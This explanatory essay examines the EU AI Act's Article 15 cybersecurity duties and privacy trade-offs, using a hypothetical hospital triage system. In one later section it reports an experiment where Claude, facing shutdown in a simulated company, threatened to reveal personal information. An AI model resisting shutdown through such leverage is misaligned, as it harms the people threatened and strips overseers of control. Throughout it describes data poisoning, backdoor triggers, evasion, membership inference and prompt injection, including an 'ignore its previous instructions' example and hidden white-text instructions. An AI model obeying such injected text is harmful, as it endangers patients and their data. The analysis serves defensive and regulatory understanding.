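# Cybersecurity requirements for AI systems and their tension with privacy and fundamental rights

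## What does it mean for an AI system to resist attack?

Cybersecurity is the protection of computer systems against deliberate interference. AI systems pose an added difficulty because they learn much of their behaviour from data, so an attacker can sometimes change that behaviour without altering the code. Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires "high-risk" systems, which the Act regulates strictly because of their use, to withstand such attempts. Other laws protect the people whose information passes through these systems. The two sets of rules mostly support each other, but many methods of detecting attackers also involve monitoring everyone else.

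Suppose a hospital uses an AI system for triage, which means ranking emergency patients by urgency. A nurse enters a patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and complaint, and attaches any letter from the family doctor. A language model (a model trained on large amounts of text) reads this and returns an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and the system sorts the waiting list. The company that built the system trained it partly on the hospital's old records. The hospital is imaginary, but the use is realistic enough. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) evaluated several language models on the cases of 39,375 patients at a university emergency department. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

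### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists classify failures by the property the attacker has damaged. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard on AI cybersecurity from the European standards bodies, takes its definitions of these properties from an older international standard for information security. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people, organisations or processes. Integrity means accuracy and completeness. Availability means that authorised users can access and use the system when they need it.

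In the emergency department, confidentiality fails when an outsider learns from the system that a named person came in after an overdose. Integrity fails when someone tampers with the system so that it ranks a heart attack at level 4. Availability fails when the system goes down and staff have to rank forty patients on paper.

Hospitals are familiar with this last failure, which an attack can cause even if they use no AI. The Associated Press' *Cybersecurity Issue Forces a Major New Mexico Hospital to Divert Patients* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the University of New Mexico Health System diverted ambulances and cancelled appointments at more than 30 clinics after a cybersecurity incident. The Associated Press' *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026) mentions a claimed theft of patient and employee data, which would make the incident a failure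 of confidentiality too.

A loss of integrity is harder to spot, because the list still appears on time and looks normal. Models also make mistakes when nobody has attacked them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, excludes such mistakes. But a nurse who sees one odd ranking cannot tell whether it came from an attack or an ordinary mistake.

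### The model and the system around it

An AI system consists of a model, which is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and everything that makes the model usable. *Elements of Artificial Intelligence, Data Protection, Cybersecurity*, an introductory course text, compares the model to a car's engine, which goes nowhere without the rest of the car. In the hospital, the system also includes the patient database, the nurse's screen, the servers, the software that passes the doctor's letter to the model, and the log of past queries.

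An attacker can therefore target either the model or the system around it. Someone who wants a friend seen sooner may try to mislead the model, or may steal a nurse's password and edit the list by hand. Defenders can also place protections outside the model. For example, the system can include a fixed rule, independent of the model's training, that sends anyone with dangerously low blood pressure to level 1 whatever the model returns.

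### The main kinds of attack

Data poisoning is tampering with the data from which a model learns. For example, somebody with access to the hospital's archive could relabel old chest-pain cases as minor, and the next version of the model would learn to send such patients to the back of the queue. In one variant, the backdoor attack, the model behaves normally until the input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as an odd phrase in a referral letter. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* describes a hypothetical radiology case in which an insider adds about 250 poisoned images to a training set of a million. The model begins to miss early lung cancers, disproportionately in certain demographic groups. Because the errors resemble existing inequalities in health care, nobody finds the cause for years.

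In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a component used to build the system. The triage company probably started from a language model that somebody else had published. If the publisher hid a harmful behaviour in that model, the company has built the behaviour into its product. Vassilev and colleagues also use the term for attacks on federated learning, where several parties, such as a group of hospitals, train a shared model by sending in updates. In these attacks, one of the parties sends malicious updates.

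An evasion attack alters the input and leaves the model unchanged. The altered input, called an adversarial example, often differs only slightly from the original, but the model gets it wrong. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that image models misclassified as speed limit signs, and glasses that caused systems to misidentify their wearers in high-security settings. In triage, a patient might discover that a peculiar turn of phrase raises the score by two levels. Lying about chest pain is different because it would fool a nurse too, whereas evasion exploits something in the model that a human reader would pass over.

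Prompt injection is an attack on language models, which may treat the text they process as instructions. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a paper on health systems, gives an example of the direct form, in which a user tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and list all patients with an HIV diagnosis. In the indirect form, the instruction is hidden in a document. A referral letter might include an instruction that this patient go first, printed in white type on a white page so that the nurse doesn't see it.

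Confidentiality attacks use a model's outputs to recover training data, hidden instructions or the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learned in training. Membership inference, the narrowest of these attacks, infers whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An insurer that already holds an applicant's medical file might submit it to the triage system, notice that the answer has unusually high certainty, and infer that the applicant was once an emergency patient there. Model inversion recovers details of the training data, and model extraction copies the model through many queries. Vassilev and colleagues group all of these under "privacy", as is usual in their field. The legal meaning of privacy is narrower, since the theft of a company's parameters may not harm any patient.

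How far ordinary software shares these troubles varies from one attack to the next.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Does it strike ordinary software? |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Influence over some training data | Only in part: false database entries do harm, but a conventional program does not learn from them |
| Model poisoning | Influence over a pre-trained component or over updates | Yes, in a close form: attackers plant malicious code in shared software libraries |
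| Evasion | Control of an input | Only in part: malformed inputs can trigger bugs, but there is no learned behaviour to mislead |
| Prompt injection | Control of text that the model reads | It has a close relative in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form |
| Confidentiality attack | Usually no more than the ability to send queries | Data theft does; recovering training data from a model's answers needs a trained model |

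Comparing prompt injection to SQL injection is a little misleading. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but a language model receives both as text.

The triage system also faces every threat that ordinary software does, including phishing emails that steal passwords, unpatched flaws, and interception of data on the network. Both Vassilev and colleagues and the draft European standard leave these threats to other documents. A company could meet every AI-specific requirement in the draft, and an attacker could still use one stolen password to compromise the emergency department's triage system.

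### Threat models

Judging whether the triage system resists attack requires a threat model, which specifies the attacker. According to *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text for data protection officers, a threat model typically covers the system's possible weak points, the possible attackers, and the likelihood and impact of their actions. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data and the model's design and settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only use it as any user would. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but testers assume it to see the worst case. White-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defences in place.

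For the hospital, one entry might be a patient who wants to be seen sooner, knows nothing about the model, and controls only the wording of their complaint. This attack is quite likely, and each success pushes someone else down the list. Another entry might be a dismissed employee who wants revenge and whose login still works. A third might be a criminal gang that wants ransom money, has far more skill, and has no interest in the ranking. A measure that stops one of these attackers can be useless against another. For example, a cap on queries per hour hampers the insurer's guesswork but doesn't stop the letter with white type, which needs to work only once.

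### What protective measures do

The draft standard sorts measures by function: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Control means limiting the consequences of an attack. The hospital and the company could prevent some data poisoning by letting only a few named staff change training records. They could detect the rest by checking whether the share of "urgent" labels has shifted since the last version. They might respond by switching the model off and going back to triage by nurses. Resolving the problem means finding the false records, removing them and retraining the model. The fixed blood-pressure rule limits the damage throughout, including the weeks before anyone notices the attack.

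*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* recommends layers of this sort and compares them to slices of cheese whose holes rarely line up. The comparison fits accidents better than attacks, because an attacker looks for a path through the holes. Layers help most when they do not share a weakness. For example, a check that compares new training data with last year's will miss poisoned data that was already in last year's set.

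Prevention alone is not enough, even when developers are careful. Much of modern cryptography rests on proofs that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues report that the widely used machine learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that researchers have begun to prove limits on what common defences can achieve. Many defences are used because they seem to work, and a new attack may defeat them. The defender also has the harder task of covering every way in, since an attacker needs only one. The draft standard states that eliminating every cybersecurity risk is impossible and aims for an "appropriate" level of resilience.

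Resilience means keeping harm within acceptable bounds when some attacks succeed. The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a measure can reduce either. In triage, a hospital might tolerate a failure that moves a patient with a sprained wrist up three places in the queue, but it could not tolerate one that makes a stroke patient wait four hours. If the blood-pressure rule and a nurse's second look catch most of the dangerous errors, the hospital may be able to accept a model that somebody can occasionally fool. The risk that remains after all the measures is called residual risk.

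How much risk is acceptable depends on the use, so Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend a level. According to the training text for data protection officers, if existing measures cannot reduce the risk to a legally acceptable level, an organisation may have to give up AI for that purpose or use a simpler system that follows fixed rules.

### Who is responsible, and whose rights are at stake

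The law assigns duties by role. The provider, here the company, develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer, here the hospital, uses the system in its own activities. Data protection law has a separate role, the controller, who decides why and how personal data are processed. The hospital is the controller when it uses the system to triage patients. The company may also be a controller if it decides to train its next model on those patients' records for its own purposes.

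Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so a patient number and an arrival time together may count as personal data. Health data are a special category with stricter rules.

In EU law, fundamental rights are those in the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which binds the EU's institutions, and its member states when they implement EU law. In triage, a manipulated ranking threatens the rights to life and equal treatment, a leak harms private life and the protection of personal data, and heavy security duties burden the company's freedom to conduct a business.

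Most of these rights may be limited under certain conditions. Article 52(1) of the Charter (European Union, 2012) sets out these conditions, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises EU lawmakers on privacy, turned them into an ordered test (EDPS, 2019). For example, a law might require hospitals to keep the full text of everything staff enter into a triage system, along with patients' names, for two years so that investigators can trace attacks.

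1. *Legal basis.* The limit must rest on a law that people can find and whose effects they can foresee. A bare duty to "keep suitable records" might fail here.
2. *Essence.* The right must keep its basic content. In its *Schrems* judgment of 2015 the EU's Court of Justice held that a law giving public authorities generalised access to the content of electronic communications compromised the essence of the right to private life.
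3. *Legitimate aim.* The measure must serve a general interest that the EU recognises, or protect other people's rights. Safe triage qualifies, though lawmakers have to describe the aim closely enough to test the measure against it.
4. *Necessity.* The measure must work, and no less intrusive one may achieve the same. If logs without names, deleted after three months, trace attacks equally well, the law fails.
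5. *Fair balance.* Even the mildest effective measure may cost more in rights than it gains in safety.

A measure that fails one step does not proceed to the next unless it is revised. The last step in the short guide from EDPS (2020) is to assess how many people the measure affects, what type of data it involves and for how long, and how precisely the data reveal people's private lives. Safeguards such as an expiry date or outside oversight can shift this assessment back in the measure's favour.

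The test applies mainly to lawmakers. A private company faces similar demands mostly through data protection law, which sets out the Charter right in detail. The threshold for requiring justification is low in any case. EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025) cites the Court's view that a limitation exists whether or not the information is sensitive or the person has suffered any inconvenience, so keeping a routine security log that contains names counts as one.

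### Security as a condition of privacy, and as an intrusion on it

*Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) shows that security can both protect privacy and conflict with it. The Court of Justice examined a directive that made telecommunications companies retain data about their customers' communications to help fight serious crime. The Court found that the directive left the essence of data protection intact because companies had to take technical and organisational measures against the loss or alteration of the data. On that reasoning, data protection requires security, since personal data that anyone can steal or change are not protected. Yet the Court struck the directive down because its interference with private life and data protection went beyond what was strictly necessary. The directive's aim was to protect the public from crime, but the same conflict arises when the aim is to protect a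 computer system. The hospital's log may be the only way to discover that a letter carried hidden instructions, but it is also a second copy of what patients said about their illnesses, which more people can read and which is itself worth stealing.

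## What does the EU AI Act require of high-risk systems?

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider to ensure that a high-risk system can withstand attack. In the hospital example, the company must build the triage system to meet Article 15, while the hospital, as deployer, has lighter duties. The article has only five paragraphs, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, and most disagreements about it concern single words.

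A court would read those words alongside the Act's recitals, the numbered explanations that come before the articles. Recitals are not binding on their own, but *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) points out that the EU's Court of Justice gives them a lot of weight. The paper compares the wording of Article 15 with the vocabulary of machine learning research and finds several places where the two don't match, or where the law's own terms conflict.

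### The wording, paragraph by paragraph

Under paragraph 1, high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes an earlier draft that tied the level to the system's intended purpose. The final paragraph omits that link, but the omission changes little because Article 8 makes the intended purpose relevant to all the requirements for high-risk systems.

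Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "other relevant performance metrics". Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Neither mentions cybersecurity by name, but the hospital would still learn something about it, because Article 13 requires the instructions to cover the expected level of cybersecurity and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it.

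Paragraph 4 covers accidental failures. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when the system interacts with people or other systems. The provider must take "technical and organisational measures", which may include backups and fail-safe plans. The matching recital, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75* page, adds mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation. Systems that keep learning after release need protection against feedback loops. If the triage system retrained on its own past rankings, a group of patients it once ranked too low would appear in the records as less urgent, and the next version would learn to repeat the mistake.

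Paragraph 5 deals with attackers, in three steps:

1. Systems must be "resilient" when "unauthorised third parties" try to exploit a weakness to change how the system is used, what it produces or how well it works.
2. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".
3. For vulnerabilities specific to AI, the solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks or "model flaws".

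Prompt injection is missing from the list, although it was well known by the time the Act passed. The omission probably does no harm, because the Act describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which covers a referral letter with hidden instructions. The list is also not exhaustive, since the solutions must "include" these measures. The words "where appropriate" mean that a provider need not defend against attacks that cannot reach its system.

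Recital 76 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) confirms that the duty extends beyond the model. Attackers may exploit AI-specific assets, such as training data and trained models, or the system's other digital assets and underlying computing infrastructure. The recital also mentions membership inference, which the article covers only under the general term "confidentiality attacks".

| | Paragraph 4: robustness | Paragraph 5: cybersecurity |
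|---|---|---|
| Cause of the trouble | Errors, faults, inconsistencies | Attempts by unauthorised third parties |
| Level required | "As resilient as possible" | "Resilient" |
| Measures named | Technical and organisational | Technical |
| In the hospital | A new monitor sends blood pressure in a different format, and the model misreads it | A letter carries hidden instructions to rank the patient first |

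### How much security is enough?

"Appropriate" means that the same defence can be enough for one system but not for another. Suppose a hiring tool and the triage system contain the same language model. The hiring tool runs on one company's internal network, and a person reads every application. The triage system takes in letters from hundreds of outside practices, its users are in a hurry, and a wrong answer can kill someone. A filter that catches most hidden instructions might be enough for the hiring tool, but the hospital would need another defence against the ones the filter misses.

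The Act sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on how to assess robustness under the Act, finds that the definition of robustness and the related provisions are still not specific enough. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into a checklist for providers of hiring tools. The provider has to choose an indicator of cybersecurity, decide what value is appropriate (the checklist gives none), and consider whether the security measures affect the other high-risk requirements.

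Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to run a risk management process over the system's whole life, covering both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The risk that remains after the measures are in place must be judged acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall, because several small risks can add up to a large one. Article 9 also sets an order of preference among measures. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks that remain, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

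For the letter with white type, the company could first make the system read only text that a person would see. That removes the invisible instruction, but a visible sentence could still sway the model. The company might therefore add a control, such as the fixed blood-pressure rule, and warn nurses that a letter can distort a ranking. The remaining risk is that a patient with normal blood pressure and a serious condition drops down the queue because someone else's letter manipulated the ranking. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how often this would happen and how long the patient would wait. The company makes this judgement first, and an authority may later disagree.

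This reliance on process is typical of the Act. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) breaks Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements, which four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research classified. Only a minority directly address a source of risk specific to AI, such as incomplete training data. Most require the provider to run a process or produce a document. Lawyers might have classified some borderline cases differently, but the overall pattern fits a law modelled on product safety, in which the legislator sets goals and procedures and leaves the technical detail to standards.

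#### The state of the art

Article 8 requires compliance in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The phrase, which also appears on the European Commission's *Recital 74* page, is best read as what specialists broadly accept as good practice. On that reading, a provider does not have to adopt a defence that one laboratory published last month, but it cannot keep relying on one that specialists have known for years to be broken.

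If Article 9 is taken seriously, a provider should not sell an AI system for a use in which it cannot reduce the security risks to an acceptable level. This applies even when no adequate defence exists, as specialists may agree is the case for some risks. A provider might argue that it has complied by using everything the "state of the art" offers, but a risk does not become acceptable just because nobody knows how to reduce it.

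The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), guidance from its in-house scientists at the Joint Research Centre, supports this stricter reading. It applies the duty to the AI system as a whole, and only indirectly to the model. The provider assesses the security risks in light of the system's design, then combines established cybersecurity practice with controls specific to AI, as an ongoing process. Because defences for models have limits, a system with a vulnerable model may still comply if other measures effectively mitigate the risks. But according to the guidance, some high-risk systems built on emerging AI technologies may be unable to comply. The guidance does not bind courts, and it analysed the Commission's proposal before the final text existed. Its main points still fit the final text, which also places the duty on "high-risk AI systems".

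Nolte and colleagues point out that a system-wide duty is hard to meet in practice because machine learning research concentrates on models. A laboratory may find that small changes of wording mislead a triage model in 8 per cent of cases. The provider cannot tell from that figure how many patients would wait too long once the blood-pressure rule and the nurse's judgement are taken into account. The risk assessment that the Joint Research Centre recommends is the right legal answer, but the provider still has to estimate how the model's mistakes would affect patients, and there is much less research to draw on for that.

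System-level protection must also work when the model does not follow its instructions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) discusses AI agents, which are systems that take actions by themselves, such as sending messages or editing files. Developers usually give the underlying language model standing instructions, called a system prompt. According to the paper, a system prompt telling the model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. The same reasoning applies to a triage prompt that tells the model to ignore any commands in referral letters. A stronger measure is to give the model no technical means of changing other patients' rankings, so that a successful injection can affect only the patient whose letter contains it.

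#### Consistency over the lifecycle

Nolte and colleagues note that the Act defines neither "lifecycle" nor "consistent" performance. For accuracy, consistency fairly clearly means that a system should not, for example, rank patients well in January and badly in June. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) observe in *Regulating AI Agents* that evaluators usually measure consistency as variation in accuracy or robustness over time.

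Cybersecurity fits this approach less well, because it can decline while the system stays the same. The triage model might resist every known attack when the hospital installs it, but six months later somebody could publish a phrase that reliably raises a patient's score. The system would then be less secure, even though its accuracy on ordinary patients hadn't changed and a test comparing its answers before and after would find no difference.

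Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires consistency "in those respects", which include cybersecurity, so the better reading is that the provider must maintain the level of protection as attacks improve. Article 9 supports this reading because it describes risk management as a continuous process with regular review. Article 15 therefore requires more than a single test before sale, and the company needs a way to learn about new attacks after the hospital has bought the system.

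### Accidents and attacks

According to Nolte and colleagues, robustness in paragraph 4 concerns problems with unintentional causes, while cybersecurity in paragraph 5 concerns those with deliberate causes. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both. Non-adversarial robustness includes coping with a new X-ray machine that produces slightly different images, and adversarial robustness includes resisting inputs that somebody has altered to mislead the model. An engineer may therefore look for the Act's rules on adversarial examples in paragraph 4, when they are in paragraph 5. Even specialists in the Act sometimes confuse the terms. Gardhouse and colleagues, for example, at one point describe robustness as the ability to keep working when people deliberately try to subvert a system's safeguards.

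The split also conflicts with older EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up a European system of security certificates, defines cybersecurity as the activities needed to protect systems, their users and other affected people from cyber threats, which include accidents as well as attacks. The AI Act nevertheless accepts certificates under the 2019 law as evidence that a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. Nolte and colleagues argue that this implies the broader definition, which contradicts the division between paragraphs 4 and 5.

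The contradiction is less serious than it looks. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a certificate counts only for the requirements it covers. A certificate that also covers accidental data loss proves more than paragraph 5 requires, which does no harm. A certificate that left out AI-specific attacks would be more dangerous, but under the same rule the provider would have to prove resistance to those attacks separately.

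Weaknesses that fall under both paragraphs are a harder problem. For example, the phrase "like an elephant on my chest" might raise a patient's score by two levels. A patient who happens to use it triggers a fault, while one who learned it from an online forum and uses it to jump the queue carries out an attack. The model makes the same mistake in both cases, and the hospital may never find out which one occurred.

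The wording of the two paragraphs would then matter, because it sets different levels of protection. Systems must be "as resilient as possible" against faults but only "resilient" against attacks, a difference that Nolte and colleagues highlight. Taken literally, the law would require more protection against faults than against attacks, which is hard to justify for a triage system.

But "as possible" can also soften a duty, so that systems need only be as resilient as is achievable. The drafting history favours this reading. The draft quoted in *The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* required systems to be "resilient" against faults, and lawmakers added "as possible" later, perhaps because they accepted that no provider can rule out every error. On this reading, paragraph 5 is stricter, but it is not absolute, because its second sentence requires only technical solutions that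 are appropriate to the risks.

Neither reading is certain, and no court has chosen between them. The difference probably matters little to a company designing a system. If one weakness can lead to both accidents and attacks, the company has to fix it to whichever standard is higher, and Article 9 applies to the residual risk in either case. The wording could matter more after an incident, when the company's lawyers have a reason to argue about which paragraph applies.

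### Loose terms in paragraph 5

"Model flaws" has no settled meaning in law or machine learning, as Nolte and colleagues observe. It is also an odd item in the list, because the others are attacks or means of attack, while a flaw is a property of the model. The term is better read narrowly, as a weakness in the model that an attacker could exploit and that the other items do not already cover. If it meant any defect, paragraph 5 would cover much of the same ground as paragraph 4. The narrower reading still keeps the list from going out of date. The vagueness is a burden for providers, who cannot test for an unnamed flaw, but "where appropriate" should protect them from blame for a weakness that no competent specialist would have looked for.

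The paper also criticises paragraph 5 for mentioning only technical solutions, although paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures. This gap, if real, would be serious because the success of many attacks on the triage system depends on organisational matters, such as who may change training records and how quickly an account is closed when an employee leaves. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that deployers must take organisational measures, but only to ensure they use the system according to its instructions.

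The omission of the word "organisational" from paragraph 5 probably changes little. The paragraph's first sentence requires a resilient system without limiting the means, and its later sentences regulate technical solutions without excluding other measures. Recital 76 calls for "suitable measures, such as security controls". The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity includes organisational measures, so a provider who follows it would have to take them anyway. However, a draft standard cannot add a legal duty, and a provider who wants to do the minimum could still argue that the legislator left the word out deliberately.

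#### Which vulnerabilities are specific to AI?

The list in paragraph 5 applies to "AI specific vulnerabilities", which the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues suggest treating a vulnerability as specific to AI if it would disappear when the model is replaced with a non-AI component that does the same job.

The vulnerability exploited by the letter with white type is specific to AI, so paragraph 5 requires appropriate measures against it. If the language model were replaced with a points table, in which a fast pulse scores two, a low blood pressure scores three, and so on, the hidden sentence would do nothing, because no component would treat text as instructions.

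The dismissed employee's still-active login can be an ordinary vulnerability or an AI-specific one, depending on how he uses it. If he moves a name up the waiting list, the vulnerability is ordinary, because he could do the same with the points table in place of the model. If he relabels old chest-pain cases as minor in the archive from which the model learns, the vulnerability is AI-specific. The false labels would not affect triage with the points table, since it does not learn from records.

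So the test works better for attack methods than for the faults that let attackers in. The Act specifically lists data poisoning, so the company's duty applies even though the attack began with an ordinary login. Article 15 also covers ordinary vulnerabilities, because the general duty in paragraph 5 applies to all "system vulnerabilities". The classification matters mainly for choosing technical guidance. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law*, the draft cybersecurity standard covers only the AI-specific aspects, so a provider that relied on it alone could miss the forgotten account.

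### Who is an "unauthorised third party"?

An outside criminal who breaks into the triage system is plainly an unauthorised third party. Who else counts is uncertain, because the Act does not define the phrase and the recitals vary the wording. Recital 76 has "malicious third parties", while the European Commission's *Recital 77* page has "unauthorised third parties", as the article does. The difference matters for a security researcher who probes the system without permission to report its weaknesses, since that researcher is unauthorised but not malicious. The article's own wording should prevail, so the researcher should count, and good intentions would be a strange reason to excuse a weak system.

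It is harder to say whether insiders count as unauthorised third parties. The dismissed employee has lost his authorisation, even if nobody has closed his account. But a nurse who still works at the hospital and tampers with the system for a friend has permission to use it, and as a member of the deployer's staff she is not obviously a third party. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, does define "third party", and its definition excludes staff who are authorised to process the data. A nurse who goes beyond what her job allows arguably becomes a third party under that definition. If the same reasoning applied to the AI Act, authorisation would depend on what a person is allowed to do with the system, and the nurse would be unauthorised when she tampers with the rankings.

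But the GDPR's definition of "third party" also excludes the person the data are about. A patient could therefore never be a third party, even though a patient who wants to be seen sooner is one of the most likely attackers in the hospital's threat model. The definition serves a different purpose, and copying it unchanged into the AI Act would defeat the point of paragraph 5.

The same question arises when people manipulate a system they are allowed to use. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's office. Employees talked it into steep discounts. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Everyone involved had permission to talk to the machine, and nobody broke into it. A vending machine is not a high-risk system, but a nurse or patient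 could manipulate a triage system in the same way.

Gardhouse and colleagues read Article 15 as covering users who deliberately subvert a system's safeguards. The text mentions only third parties, but the broader reading suits its purpose, since a patient who is allowed to describe symptoms is still not authorised to manipulate the ranking. If a court preferred the narrow reading, the gap would be limited. The provider would still owe protection under Article 9, which requires the risk management process to address reasonably foreseeable misuse, and people trying to jump a queue are easy to foresee.

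The AI system itself fits the phrase "third party" least well, since the phrase normally means a person or organisation. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues recount, Claude worked in a simulated company and learned from emails that the management planned to shut it down. It threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. No outsider had attacked the system, and the harmful behaviour came from the component that paragraph 5 is supposed to protect.

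Paragraph 4 comes closer, because it covers faults "within the system". But Gardhouse and colleagues consider it too focused on technical faults and feedback loops to deal with a system that pursues its goals in unintended ways. By contrast, the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models covers both insiders and models that copy themselves out of the provider's control. Different people wrote the code, later and for different duties, so its wider coverage does not show that Article 15 deliberately leaves these cases out. For high-risk systems, Article 9 and the Act's separate requirement of human oversight are again a more reliable basis for addressing such behaviour, though neither was written with it in mind.

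### When the duties begin

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency triage;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules under Annex I, such as medical devices.

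A triage system can belong to both groups if it also counts as a medical device. The recital that explains the new dates doesn't give a date for that case, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier date.

The delay happened mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, one harmonised standard on quality management was out, and the rest, including the one on cybersecurity, were still in development.

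The amending regulation also allows the Commission to limit Articles 9 to 15 for some Annex I products, where other EU product law already gives at least equivalent protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which products. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules. Under certain conditions, a system can satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products.

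Systems already on the market benefit from a further exception. If the company lawfully sells the first unit of its triage system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A "significant change" to the design ends the exception, which could discourage repairs that security depends on. If the company discovers in 2028 that somebody poisoned its training data, it may need to retrain the model and rebuild the way the system reads letters. The recital leaves unclear whether such a repair is a significant change. If it is, the company that fixes its system must meet Article 15 in full, while a competitor that leaves an equally old system alone does not have to.

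## Which other security rules apply to the same system?

The AI Act leaves other security laws in place, and three organisations in the triage example may have duties under them. The company that built the system may have to follow rules on medical devices or on digital products in general. The hospital runs a critical service, so it must protect its networks whether or not it uses AI. The publisher of the language model underlying the system has separate duties if that model is among the most capable.

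### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", which are hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. These products range from baby monitors to operating systems, and most contain no AI.

The triage system probably falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Article 2 excludes products covered by the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, and software that helps staff decide how urgently a particular patient needs treatment is likely to be a medical device. According to a recital, the medical rules already require manufacturers to manage risks and set out IT security measures. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) also cites the Medical Devices Regulation as a sector law with security requirements for AI. The company must therefore meet both the medical rules and Article 15 of the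 AI Act, and it cannot use the Cyber Resilience Act to prove that it has done so.

The hiring tool from the previous section is a better example. It is a high-risk system but not a medical device, and the employer installs it on its own servers. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the European Commission's guidance, explains why the installation matters. Software counts as a product if the user receives it and runs it on their own computers, while software that runs only on the maker's computers is usually a service. If the maker turned the hiring tool into a website, the Cyber Resilience Act would usually stop applying, although the risk to applicants would be the same. But if an installed program depends on the maker's server to rank the applications, the law also covers the ranking done on that server.

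#### The essential requirements

The law's "essential requirements" have two parts. The first concerns the product, which must have an appropriate level of security for its risks. The manufacturer carries out a risk assessment to decide which of the more specific requirements apply. For the hiring tool, they would probably include:

- no known exploitable vulnerabilities when the product goes on sale;
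- secure default settings and a way to install security updates;
- access controls, encryption and protection against unauthorised changes to data;
- few points of entry for attackers, and limits on the damage if one gets in;
- no more data than the tool needs for its purpose;
- logs of relevant internal activity, which the user can switch off.

The last two can conflict, because a log of who opened which application is personal data. The right to switch off the log gives applicants little help, since the "user" is presumably the employer.

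The second part covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must list the product's components, test its security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, and give outsiders a way to report them. These duties last for a support period of at least five years, unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Orrick notes that the manufacturer must review whether new threats require new tests, so repeating an unchanged test is not enough.

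The Cyber Resilience Act is also clearer than the AI Act about repairs. Under its recital 39, a security update that reduces risk without changing the product's purpose is not a "substantial modification", so the maker does not have to repeat the full assessment of the product. However, the recital mainly describes small changes to source code, and retraining a poisoned model is a much larger change.

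#### The Article 12 route

Article 12 lets some high-risk AI systems use the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15. There are three conditions:

1. The product meets the essential requirements for products.
2. The manufacturer's processes meet the requirements for handling vulnerabilities.
3. The EU declaration of conformity, in which the manufacturer states that the product complies, demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

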